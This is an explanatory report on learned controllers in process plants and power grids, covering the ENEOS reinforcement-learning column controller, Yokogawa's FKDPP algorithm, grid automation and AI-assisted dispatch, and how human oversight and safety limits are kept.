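In January 2022, a machine-learning controller began adjusting two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, without anyone approving its moves. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of the chemical company JSR at the time. This is probably the best-documented case of machine learning directly controlling equipment in a process plant.

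### The butadiene column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat supplies some of the energy and steam the rest. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, because swings harm the product, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Weather and changes in the feed repeatedly upset this balance. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that they had tried and failed to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control, the family of methods that includes MPC.

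Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplies the plant's DCS, started the project with the plant in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the controller learned there by trial and error, so its early mistakes did no damage. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then tested the controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and later against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. If the engineers couldn't explain the controller's behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they resumed training it.

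For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed each valve setting it recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. On 17 January 2022 it began sending its settings to the DCS directly. It ran this way for 35 days (840 hours), until 21 February, with no manual takeover and no off-spec product. Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds in that time.

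The ENEOS controller has unusually direct authority because it sets valve openings itself instead of leaving them to a PID loop. In *Hydrocarbon Processing*'s *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, distinguishes this kind of software from software that suggests targets to operators and software that enters targets into conventional loops.

Rule-based limits restrict what the controller can do. The plant's alarms and emergency shutdown systems stay active, as do its interlocks, which block an action unless preset conditions hold. Operators can also switch the controller off and return to normal DCS operation. They would then presumably have to adjust these two valves by hand again, since conventional control never worked well for them, so the fallback depends on operators still knowing how to do this.

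Operators had the power to switch the controller off, but at first they were hesitant to do so. During the 35 days, several phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Staff now report that they are comfortable with it and sometimes learn from watching it.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By then it had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. In 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura reported more than four years of routine operation with no problems caused by the model. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and ENEOS would like to narrow that to about 2%.

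The accounts differ on how much the model changed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa presented the model as robust because the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But the later case study describes a new, more stable version, revised by Yokogawa using data from the plant, that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different changes, but if they refer to the same one, the claim of robustness is much weaker.

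### How the controller learns

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and presented it in 2018. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to favour those that lead to high rewards.

The reward that engineers choose largely determines how the controller behaves. For example, they might subtract 1 point for a level error of 1%, 4 points for 2% and 9 points for 3%, and also subtract 5 points for each tonne of steam used. The controller will then let the level drift by 2% to save a tonne of steam, but not by 3%. If the steam penalty is only 3 points a tonne, the controller won't allow the 2% drift either.

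Dynamic policy programming is the method for turning rewards into a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, start with a controller that pays a penalty for departing from its previous policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. From this they derive an update rule:

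Ψₖ₊₁(x,a) = Ψₖ(x,a) + r(x,a) + γ·E[Mₖ(x′)] − Mₖ(x)

Here x is the state of the plant, a is an action, and Ψ is the action's score in that state. The reward is r, and the next state is x′. M is the average score of the available actions, weighted by how often the current policy chooses each one. E is the expected value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The controller chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(ηΨ), where η sets how strongly it favours high-scoring actions.

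For example, suppose the controller can open a valve slightly or leave it alone. Both actions start with a score of 0, so it chooses each half the time. Opening the valve earns a reward of 1, and leaving it alone earns 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores later rewards and sets η to 1. After one update, the scores are 1 and 0, and the controller opens the valve 73% of the time. After the second, the scores are 1.27 and −0.73, and it opens the valve 88% of the time. After the third, it does so 95% of the time. A method that always took the action with the best estimate would open the valve 100% of the time after the first update.

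The gradual approach helps when the data are noisy. If a fluke in the fourth trial makes leaving the valve alone look better by 1 point, the gap between the scores falls from 3 to 2, and the controller still opens the valve 88% of the time. A method that relied only on the latest estimate would switch to the wrong action. Azar and colleagues proved a limit on how far their method can fall short of the best policy. It depends on the average of the errors over all rounds, whereas the standard limits for older methods depend on the largest error. But averaging only helps with errors that cancel out, so if a simulator always underestimates how quickly the column responds, more training on it won't correct the mistake.

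The basic method stores a score for every combination of state and action, which is impractical for a real plant. Even if each of 12 measurements could take only three values, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, possible states. A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two situations are, lets the controller estimate the score in a new situation from those it has already sampled, giving more weight to the similar ones. The amount of calculation then depends on the number of samples instead of the number of possible states. The researchers in Nara first used the kernel version on robots, including a mechanical hand that learned to unscrew a bottle cap.

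Factorising reduces the number of scores the controller has to compute. If a plant has five valves and each has five possible moves, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations to score. Scoring each valve's moves separately reduces this to 25. With two valves, as at ENEOS, the number falls from 25 to 10, which saves very little computation. On a larger unit, factorising can make an otherwise impossible calculation feasible. The likely disadvantage is that separate scores can miss moves that only work well together.

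In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a related algorithm on a simulation of an entire chemical plant. They factorised the actions and used a faster approximation of the kernel. The controller learned a stable policy without being given a model of the plant, and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

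FKDPP also needs little training. *Smart control, real impact*, by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) at Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, puts the number at about 30 learning trials in simulation. The controller seems not to change between versions, which makes it much easier to test. The paper describes it as constantly learning, but the paper's diagram shows engineers training a model away from the plant and then installing the finished version. ENEOS staff also describe a current model and a new one they are building, and plan to go back to the current one if the new one fails.

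The same diagram shows a newer method that uses deep learning to generate the simulator from two years of plant records. This saves engineers a lot of work, but the plant records could have the same problem as the records from buildings that Luo and colleagues used, in which many settings never changed.

### Reinforcement learning compared with MPC

MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step while the plant is running. Reinforcement learning does most of its computing beforehand, so the trained controller needs very little computation during operation. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) counts this as an advantage when a process is so uncertain that the optimisation problem becomes too large to solve in time.

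MPC handles limits better than ordinary reinforcement learning does, because its optimiser rejects any move that it predicts would break one. Ordinary reinforcement learning often just penalises breaking a limit. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, describes FKDPP similarly in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), saying that the controller has boundaries and receives a growing punishment as it moves away from the desired outcome. A penalty discourages a bad move but doesn't make it impossible, which is a good reason for ENEOS to have separate rule-based limits. Researchers are also trying to build limits into the learning itself. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) cites methods with chance constraints, which keep the probability of crossing a limit below a chosen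 value.

### Fadhili and other installations

The largest FKDPP installation that Yokogawa has announced is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. There, FKDPP controls acid gas removal, which takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. A solution of amine, a chemical that binds to these gases, absorbs them in one column. Steam heats the solution in a second column to drive them off, and pumps return it to the first. Enough amine must circulate to remove the impurities, but any excess wastes steam and electricity.

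According to Yokogawa (2025), several coordinated FKDPP agents control this process directly. Engineers trained them on a simulator and introduced them one part of the unit at a time, in three phases, with the existing safety functions in place. In its first results, announced in October 2025, Yokogawa reported that amine and steam use had fallen by 10% to 15%, power use had fallen by about 5%, and operators were intervening much less often. These figures are best treated as provisional, because Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way and did not say how long the agents had been running or what period it had compared them with.

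If the Fadhili results hold up, they will be stronger evidence than the ENEOS results that the method can work beyond a single difficult column. But Fadhili also adds a new problem, because when several agents act on connected equipment, each agent's moves disturb the others, as happens with cascaded control loops of similar speed.

Other uses are further from heavy industry. ISA's *Case Study AI Based Autonomous Control* covers one at a Japanese semiconductor plant. Gopalakrishnan reports that the software cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240 in a trial at a Japanese craft brewery. Gopalakrishnan expects a typical project to take one to two years, mostly because of the testing a live plant requires.

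The software usually runs on a separate computer between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model and sends its commands to the distributed control system (DCS). In February 2023, Yokogawa also launched a version for edge controllers, which are small computers close to the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023).

### Neural networks in older control systems

Neural networks had been influencing valves for decades before the ENEOS trial, mostly through setpoints. In the 1990s, the Texas company Pavilion Technologies sold MPC software that used neural networks as process models. Polymer plants were a natural market because their processes respond differently with each grade of plastic, so a single linear model fits them poorly. The software set targets, and conventional control loops adjusted the valves to meet them. Rockwell Automation bought Pavilion in 2007 and kept the technology in its product range.

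Coal-fired power stations used neural networks to tune combustion. GNOCIS, a system that British and American power companies developed in the 1990s, learned how air and fuel settings affected a boiler's efficiency and nitrogen oxide emissions. Stations could run it in an advisory mode or let it write setpoints in closed loop. Coal plant closures have since shrunk the market for such systems in Europe and North America.

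Cement kilns have had automatic supervision for even longer, but much of it involves no learning. Around 1980, the Danish company F.L. Smidth introduced kiln controllers based on fuzzy logic, which turned operators' rules of thumb into calculations. Later products, such as ABB's Expert Optimizer, combined such rules with model predictive control and neural networks.

The Houston company Imubit now sells refineries neural-network controllers that learn from a plant's data and write setpoints in closed loop. Conventional model predictive control (MPC) is still the usual choice. Lang, in a 2023 master's thesis on reinforcement learning for the process industry, treats MPC as the current benchmark in advanced process control.

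Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known example outside process plants. Gamble and Gao reported in 2018 that the version with direct control was saving around 30% of cooling energy on average, up from about 12% when it started. Luo and colleagues later measured savings of about 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings. Gao went on to co-found Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for data-centre cooling.

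### Savings, baselines and reliability

Nearly all the figures for ENEOS and Fadhili come from Yokogawa or its customers. Even the 2026 report in Control Global was part of coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. According to Gopalakrishnan, ENEOS calculated the 40% saving itself. That is somewhat better than a supplier's estimate, but ENEOS also has an interest in protecting a public success. Outside researchers would need the plant's data to check the saving.

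The 40% saving is also easy to misread. Donepudi and colleagues apply it to the column's steam consumption, but a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If, for example, that was half of the column's steam, the column's total steam use fell by 20%. In either case, the figure doesn't cover energy use elsewhere on the site.

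The comparison with manual control matters more. An operator who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes, among other duties, will leave a safety margin and use extra steam. Almost any automatic controller that could do the job would probably save some of that steam. The 40% therefore measures the benefit of automating the task, and only part of that may be due to machine learning. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the learned controller roughly matched a good model-based one, which supports this interpretation. ENEOS says its conventional controllers couldn't do the job at all. That is a strong practical reason to use the new one, but a better-designed MPC might also have worked. A fairer test would alternate between the two controllers every few days over a season, so that weather and feed affected both equally.

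The controller's four years of use are more persuasive than its savings, because ENEOS could have switched it off at any time and chose to keep it. Staff at the plant want to try it next on polymerisation, which they expect to be harder.

Four years without a problem is not enough to show that serious failures are very rare. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, and a controller runs for a given period without one, the rate could still be as high as about three failures per period of that length (at 95% confidence). For the first 840 hours, that is one failure every 280 hours. For four years, or about 35,000 hours, it is one about every 16 months, though the true rate may be far lower. Sakura's rule that the AI must never be the only safety barrier is therefore sensible however well the controller has behaved.

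It is hard to say how many plants use learned controllers. Qin and Badgwell's 2003 survey of MPC suppliers counted about 4,500 applications with linear models and 93 with nonlinear ones. Of the nonlinear applications, 43 used Pavilion's neural networks, or roughly 1% of all the MPC applications counted. The survey is too old to describe current use, and it left out systems that companies had built for themselves.

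More recent evidence is indirect. Yokogawa's own survey in February 2022 found no other AI that directly changed valve settings in a chemical plant. A year later, the research firm IoT Analytics searched public sources and found no earlier case of a plant formally adopting reinforcement learning for direct control. Plants don't always publicise their control systems, so both searches could have missed cases. In another Yokogawa survey, of 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturers in 2021, 42% expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. That figure doesn't show how many of those companies had let a learned model move a valve.

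## What is automated and what is learned in grid operation

Grid equipment continually acts automatically, but very little of this automation involves machine learning. Protective relays, automatic generation control, economic dispatch, voltage control and fault isolation can all change the flow of power without a person choosing each action. They normally use fixed formulas, if-then logic or conventional optimisation. Machine learning is mostly used alongside them, for forecasts and advice, though a county in eastern China began testing an apparent exception in 2026.

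### The automatic functions

A protective relay follows settings that engineers calculate in advance. One common type, the inverse-time overcurrent relay, trips sooner when the fault current is larger. On a standard curve, the delay in seconds is:

t = 0.14·T / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the threshold above which the relay starts timing, and T is a multiplier that lengthens or shortens the delay. With T at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second at twice the threshold current and after 0.3 seconds at ten times. Engineers stagger these delays so that the relay nearest the fault trips first. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise faults, but real training data is scarce because faults are rare, and engineers must be able to work out afterwards why a relay tripped.

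Automatic generation control is just as formulaic. Each operator keeps supply and demand matched in its own area, and the program measures how far the area is from doing its share. This quantity is the area control error (ACE). Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, the North American formula is:

ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10B(Fa − Fs)

NIa is the area's actual net exports in megawatts, and NIs is its scheduled net exports. Fa and Fs are the actual and scheduled frequency. B, the frequency bias, is the area's expected response to a change in frequency. It is negative by convention. Its units are megawatts per 0.1 Hz, so the formula multiplies it by 10.

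Suppose an area is exporting 480 MW against a schedule of 500 MW, its B is −200 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low. The first part of the formula gives −20 MW. The second gives −10 × (−200) × (−0.02), or −40 MW. ACE is therefore −60 MW, which means the area is generating too little. The program divides the shortfall among the participating plants, for example 30, 18 and 12 MW, and signals them to raise output. No person makes that decision, and the program uses no machine learning to make it. Engineers set B partly from the area's response to past disturbances, but B is a single number they can check by hand.

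The frequency term keeps an area from cancelling the help it gives its neighbours. If a power station fails in a neighbouring area and the frequency drops by the same 0.02 Hz, governors in this area add about 40 MW and exports rise to 540 MW. ACE is then 40 − 40 = 0, so the program leaves the extra power flowing.

Economic dispatch sets the plants' basic output levels, usually every five minutes in US markets. It finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading the network. Suppose demand is 900 MW, plant A can supply up to 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 500 MW at $35. The cheapest solution is 600 MW from A and 300 MW from B. If the line from A can carry only 550 MW, the program moves 50 MW to B, which adds 50 × $15 = $750 an hour. Some operators have a dispatcher approve each solution before it goes out, while others let the program send it.

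The optimiser solves the problem it receives, so bad results usually come from bad inputs. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong input data for the dispatch program. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the existing rule-based checks could miss a problem for more than six months, so ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to find such problems. The tool would check the dispatch program rather than replace it. Learned demand forecasts, however, already feed into dispatch at many companies and can change its results.

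Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so much of voltage control is local. A generator's voltage regulator holds the voltage at its terminals, and a transformer changes its winding ratio, or tap, if the voltage stays outside a set band for too long. Thayer and Overbye (2020) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* that human operators still did most of the work of coordinating these devices across the transmission network in the United States. France, Italy and China have long used automatic systems that coordinate voltage over whole regions by conventional calculation, so "automatic voltage control" at a Chinese utility doesn't necessarily involve machine learning.

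Automatic fault isolation works on distribution lines, which deliver power to local customers. Suppose a line has four sections with 500 customers each, and a tree falls on the second. The breaker at the start of the line trips, and all 2,000 customers lose power. Switches along the line report whether fault current passed through them, which locates the damage. The system opens the switches on either side of section two and closes the breaker again, restoring section one. If a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity, the system then closes a connecting switch to supply sections three and four, so 1,500 customers have power again within a minute or two. The logic needs a correct map of the line and a capacity check, but it does not need to be trained.

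### NERC's 2024 baseline

NERC, which writes the reliability standards for North American grids, published a survey of AI use in a white paper in November 2024. The survey had 47 responses and scored each use from 0 to 5. Load forecasting averaged 2.83. Writing switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing equipment, averaged 1.08, the lowest of the listed uses.

These averages don't show how many companies used AI for a task. If all 47 respondents scored switching orders, the average of 1.08 could mean that nearly every company gave a 1, or that about ten gave a 5 and the rest a 0.

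The high score for forecasting fits grid companies' own reports. Zheng, in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls forecasting the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations, based on experience at ISO New England, the regional grid operator. Forecasts are relatively easy to introduce because operators can compare them with what happened each day before depending on them. Operators can't check switching orders this way, because they never find out what would have happened if they had followed a different order.

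The biggest change in North America since the survey two years ago has been the introduction of language-model agents into control-room work, though people still make the decisions in the published examples.

### Agents and assistants for operators

The California ISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. About 3,000 outages are active at any time. Each outage has to fit with the others, because two that are harmless separately may overload a line together. Reviewing a day's requests takes analysts about 40 hours in total.

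Agents built with the software company OATI now check outage requests before human reviewers do. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that they analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They check the modelling and market impact, compare requests with past outages and flag anomalies. Another agent monitors critical outages for new reliability problems, and a third answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

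Khuhro is a senior executive at OATI, and the figures measure speed, not how many dangerous outages the agents catch or miss. If the 40 hours cover all 700 or so daily requests, reviewers spent about three and a half minutes on each, on average. They will probably now spend more time on the flagged requests and less on the others, which is sensible if the flags are good. But a dangerous request without a flag could get less attention than before, even though the agents have no authority to approve it.

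ERCOT's uses are more conventional. It forecasts how much charge batteries on the system will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. These forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and week. ERCOT also lists 14 potential uses, 13 of which involve prediction, detection or modelling. The other would speed up the calculation of secure plant outputs, which is so slow that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies. Separately, ERCOT suggests that language models could recommend emergency actions such as disconnecting customers. It attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining the results.

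At PJM, several projects failed for more ordinary reasons. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids very well, at least at some connections. PJM dropped it because nobody had been assigned to maintain it. PJM also dropped a project that detected unusual patterns of demand as a storm crossed the region, because it gave operators no guidance on how to respond.

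A third project came closer to control. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to cut off some customers to prevent cascading failures. PJM's tools were designed for one overloaded line and one possible equipment failure at a time, but the storm had caused 16 transmission outages and left operators with ten possible failures to guard against. Researchers developed a method that calculates the smallest cut that would relieve all the overloads together and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but in internal discussions PJM staff suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it. That check seems right for a decision to black out thousands of homes, but it means the method would save less time in the emergencies it was designed for.

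Laboratories are working on more general assistants. eGridGPT, which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory introduced in 2024, answers an operator's questions and tests possible actions on a simulated copy of the grid. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, lets language-model agents call conventional programs that calculate power flows and the effects of equipment failures. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have designed agents that follow an operator's usual steps, from finding an overload to testing a remedy. The researchers also report that language models can make up types of grid data.

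Having an assistant run a conventional calculation is a good safeguard against some of these mistakes. If a language model proposes opening a line that would overload another, the calculation should show the overload. But the calculation relies on a model of the grid, and a dangerous action can pass the test if that model lists a switch as closed when it is actually open.

In Europe, much of the research is on recommending network switching. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside substations, which costs much less than paying power stations to change output. Choosing the right change is hard because there are so many options. A substation with two busbars (the metal bars that lines connect to) and six connections can be arranged in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and ten such substations have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Since 2019, France's RTE has run competitions in which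 learned agents search for good combinations on simulated grids. TenneT, which operates the Dutch grid and part of the German one, has developed GridOptions, a tool that offers staff a choice of switching plans for the next day's overloads.

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) aims at both decision support and autonomous power systems, and argues that grid operators should bring together development work that is now scattered. Progress towards autonomy is slow, at least in the United States. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reported that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That would be a serious obstacle to letting the system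 operate a breaker.

### Learned voltage control

Researchers have studied learned control of transmission voltage more thoroughly than most other forms of direct control. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked with ISO New England to test whether such control could handle problems that worry operators. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, giving a positive reward if every voltage was between 95% and 105% of its nominal value, a negative reward if any was outside that range, and a large penalty if the simulated grid became unworkable.

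Operators worry that their models of the grid are slightly wrong. The researchers trained agents on models with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, then tested them on accurate models. The agents still corrected the voltages, usually in one step, but their settings wasted somewhat more power. This is encouraging because such errors are inevitable.

The network also changes when lines fail. On a model of the New England grid, the researchers trained an agent on 20 selected failures of one or two components, then tested it on ten it had never seen. Across 5,000 test scenarios, the agent corrected the voltages in a single step for all ten. But the simplified model has about 3,400 branches, such as lines and transformers, so almost 5.8 million pairs could fail. Ten difficult cases are a reasonable start for a research paper, but they are a very small sample of the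 failures a working controller might have to handle.

The choice of reward mattered here too. On a smaller grid with 17 adjustable transformers, an agent rewarded only for good voltages adjusted all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 cases, which would wear out equipment for little benefit. It adjusted fewer when the researchers also rewarded it for leaving transformers alone. A human operator would probably have considered the wear without being told to.

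Shi and colleagues call practical deployment "nascent", and they ran their own tests only in simulation. Thayer and Overbye were more cautious four years earlier, reporting that their agents showed promise on grids with up to 500 connection points but did not consistently beat conventional methods.

The closest thing to a deployment on a transmission grid is in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of the provincial power company. The prototype exchanges data with the energy management system (EMS) every five minutes and can compute new settings in less than 20 milliseconds. The researchers tested it on snapshots of the real grid recorded in the control centre. The tests show that it can find good settings for real conditions, but not that it ever applied them. A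 system that only advised operators could also exchange data with the EMS, so the prototype is not good evidence of closed-loop control.

### Dispatch agents in China

Chinese power companies have introduced more dispatch software based on AI than the published record shows elsewhere, and newspapers often call it an "AI dispatcher". The name covers quite different amounts of authority:

| Grid | What the software does | Status | Closed loop? |
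|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu province | Computes voltage settings | Prototype | Not shown |
| Hangzhou | Drafts plans to reroute power | In use in summer 2026 | No, staff issue the orders |
| Xiong'an | Predicts problems and ranks responses | On trial since February 2026 | No, a person confirms each instruction |
| Shenzhen | Filters alarms and checks switching orders | In use since September 2025 | Not for these tasks; unclear for fault restoration |
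| Xinchang County | Stops hydropower units and reconfigures local lines | Pilot in June 2026 | Apparently |

On 6 August 2026, a control room in Hangzhou received a warning that a 220-kilovolt substation might become overloaded. The dispatcher Mo Yajun typed the problem into the software, which produced a map of the load and a plan for supplying some customers by another route. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, quote Mo as saying that staff issue orders based on these plans and save at least half an hour compared with working them out by hand. The power company also credits the software with an 18.2% increase in supply capability. Because software can't add physical capacity to the lines, the increase presumably comes from using existing lines more fully, but it's hard to judge without a stated baseline.

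The Xiong'an system forecasts the state of the city's grid up to 48 hours ahead. When several lines fail, it drafts several plans and scores them on criteria such as the number of switches to operate and the load on the remaining lines. Dispatcher Dou Fucheng says the system can do in a minute what might otherwise take hours. According to 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, every instruction must pass a safety check, and then a person must confirm it. By late July the system had helped with more than 20 abnormal events on the real grid.

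China Daily (2025) described software in Jiaxing that helped the human dispatcher on duty deal with a tripped line a few hours after a typhoon. The article called it a "virtual chief dispatcher", which makes it sound more powerful than either of the previous two systems.

Shenzhen's model, Lingxi, influences dispatchers less obviously, by filtering alarms before they reach the dispatch desk. Between 20,000 and 30,000 alarm signals come in each day, and the number a dispatcher has to monitor has fallen from about 750 a day to fewer than 50, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). The filtering almost certainly helps dispatchers notice the alarms that remain, but a mistake in it could hide an important alarm, as a badly set alarm limit can.

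Lingxi also checks switching orders in a dozen or so seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a person. NERC's survey found little use of AI for writing such orders, but it covered a different continent, and the Shenzhen figure is for reviewing orders, not writing them. Since early 2026, Lingxi has had some part in automatic fault isolation on 10-kilovolt lines, where successful restorations take an average of 1.5 minutes. Conventional logic can restore power about as quickly, so the speed isn't evidence that the language model operates switches. The model might choose the restoration strategy, check it, or only help engineers prepare it in advance.

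The strongest example of direct control comes from Xinchang County, in Zhejiang province. On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine raised solar output so much that power began flowing backwards through the local network. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a reinforcement learning agent responded immediately. It commanded hydropower units to stop and automatically reconfigured two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

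If nobody approved these actions, the agent had control authority over both generation and switching. Xinhua Silk Road's wording suggests that it did, but journalists use "automatically" loosely, and the commands to the hydropower units could have gone to plant staff who then shut the units down. The 35- and 10-kilovolt lines belong to the local network, so a bad decision there would normally affect a county, whereas one on a 500-kilovolt line could affect several provinces. Xinchang was probably running a closed-loop trial on a distribution grid, though there is some doubt about whether the loop was closed.

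Xinhua Silk Road also reported that the area's use of renewable power had risen by about 32% from a year earlier. Weather, new solar panels and changes in demand could all have contributed, so the agent may account for only part of the rise.

No public account of these systems clearly shows a learned controller routinely running a transmission grid in closed loop. Chinese utilities and state media eagerly publicise AI projects and would have good reason to announce the first such controller, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that there isn't one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because grid companies keep many details of their control systems secret.

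The largest projects also keep people in charge. In July 2026, the Yalong River hydropower company launched a model for its 10-gigawatt base of hydro, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. It covers forecasting, dispatch, plant operation and power trading, and has cut the time for analysing river inflows and planning operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Industry insiders quoted in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) expect "AI assists, people decide" to remain the rule for a long time.

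Zhu Jizhong of South China University of Technology and colleagues propose introducing language-model agents into grid dispatch in three stages, according to a July summary by 朱 (2026), *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*. Agents would first help with demanding tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then work across several control-room desks, and finally carry out coordinated dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. At every stage, the agents could choose only from a set of safe actions, and people could take over. The final stage would give the agents control authority if supervisors could only stop actions, rather than having to approve each one.

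## Forecasts and device fleets that change power flows without approval

If an automatic dispatch program relies on a learned model's forecast, an error in the forecast changes how much power stations generate, even though the model never sends a command. Companies also use software to command thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats at once, and together these can match the output of a power station.

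### From a forecast to a generator

One model forecasts demand for the next five minutes, and another forecasts wind and solar output. The dispatch program subtracts the second forecast from the first and divides the remaining demand among the power stations, whose control loops then move their valves or water gates. Where no dispatcher has to approve the result, a change in either forecast can change the stations' output without anyone acting.

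Suppose demand will be 40,000 MW and the forecast is 1.5% too low. The program arranges for 39,400 MW of generation, which is 600 MW too little. If governors supply 1,000 MW for every 0.1 Hz drop in frequency, the frequency settles 0.06 Hz below normal until automatic generation control restores it by raising the output of plants held in reserve. Customers don't notice, but if the grid had 700 MW of this reserve, only 100 MW is left for the next unexpected shortfall.

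The next dispatch run will probably correct most of the error, because short-term forecasts usually start from the latest measured demand. An operator who sees reserves falling can also correct the forecast by hand. Checks on the input data won't catch the error, since 39,400 MW is a plausible number. The program's test for overloaded lines won't catch it either, because it assumes the forecast is right.

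Repeated errors are harder to deal with. If a model underestimates how fast rooftop solar fades at sunset, each run corrects the last error and adds a new one, so reserves stay low all evening. If the day-ahead forecast was 600 MW too low, the plants that could fill the gap may be offline, and a five-minute dispatch run can't use a plant that needs six hours to start.

Forecasts can save a lot of money by changing what plants do. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting and $20 million from optimising dispatch. Other forecasts, such as ERCOT's learned forecasts of battery charge, change nothing unless somebody acts on them. ERCOT puts these into a web tool that staff use to analyse the market.

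### Automated balancing in the Nordic countries

Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark have probably the best-documented system in which forecasts trigger changes in generation. Operators there used to decide when to ask producers for more or less power. The main reserve for this is still called the manual frequency restoration reserve (mFRR), but since 4 March 2025 an algorithm has chosen which bids to activate. *Energiaktiveringsmarknaden för mFRR* (2025), a presentation by Sweden's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, calls the new process fully automatic.

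Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025) describes how forecasts lead to balancing orders. Companies submit their final production plans and their bids to raise or lower output 45 minutes before each quarter-hour. Each country's grid operator compares the plans with its own forecasts and works out how much balancing each price zone needs. If a zone's plans provide 4,900 MW and the forecast demand is 5,000 MW, the operator requests another 100 MW. An algorithm then selects bids across the whole region, within the limits of the lines between zones. The grid operators' systems send out the orders, and the winning bidders have 12.5 minutes to deliver in full. If demand turns out to be only 4,950 MW, 50 MW of the extra power is unnecessary, and faster reserves have to offset it.

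The algorithm cannot reject a request that looks doubtful. According to Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024), a presentation of trials by the grid operators' joint programme, the algorithm is designed to meet every request for manual frequency restoration reserves (mFRR), whatever the price. In the trials, which had no operator in the loop, the share of time with no mFRR active anywhere in the region fell from 13% to 0.1%, and in Norway the activated power changed more than twice as often as under human operators.

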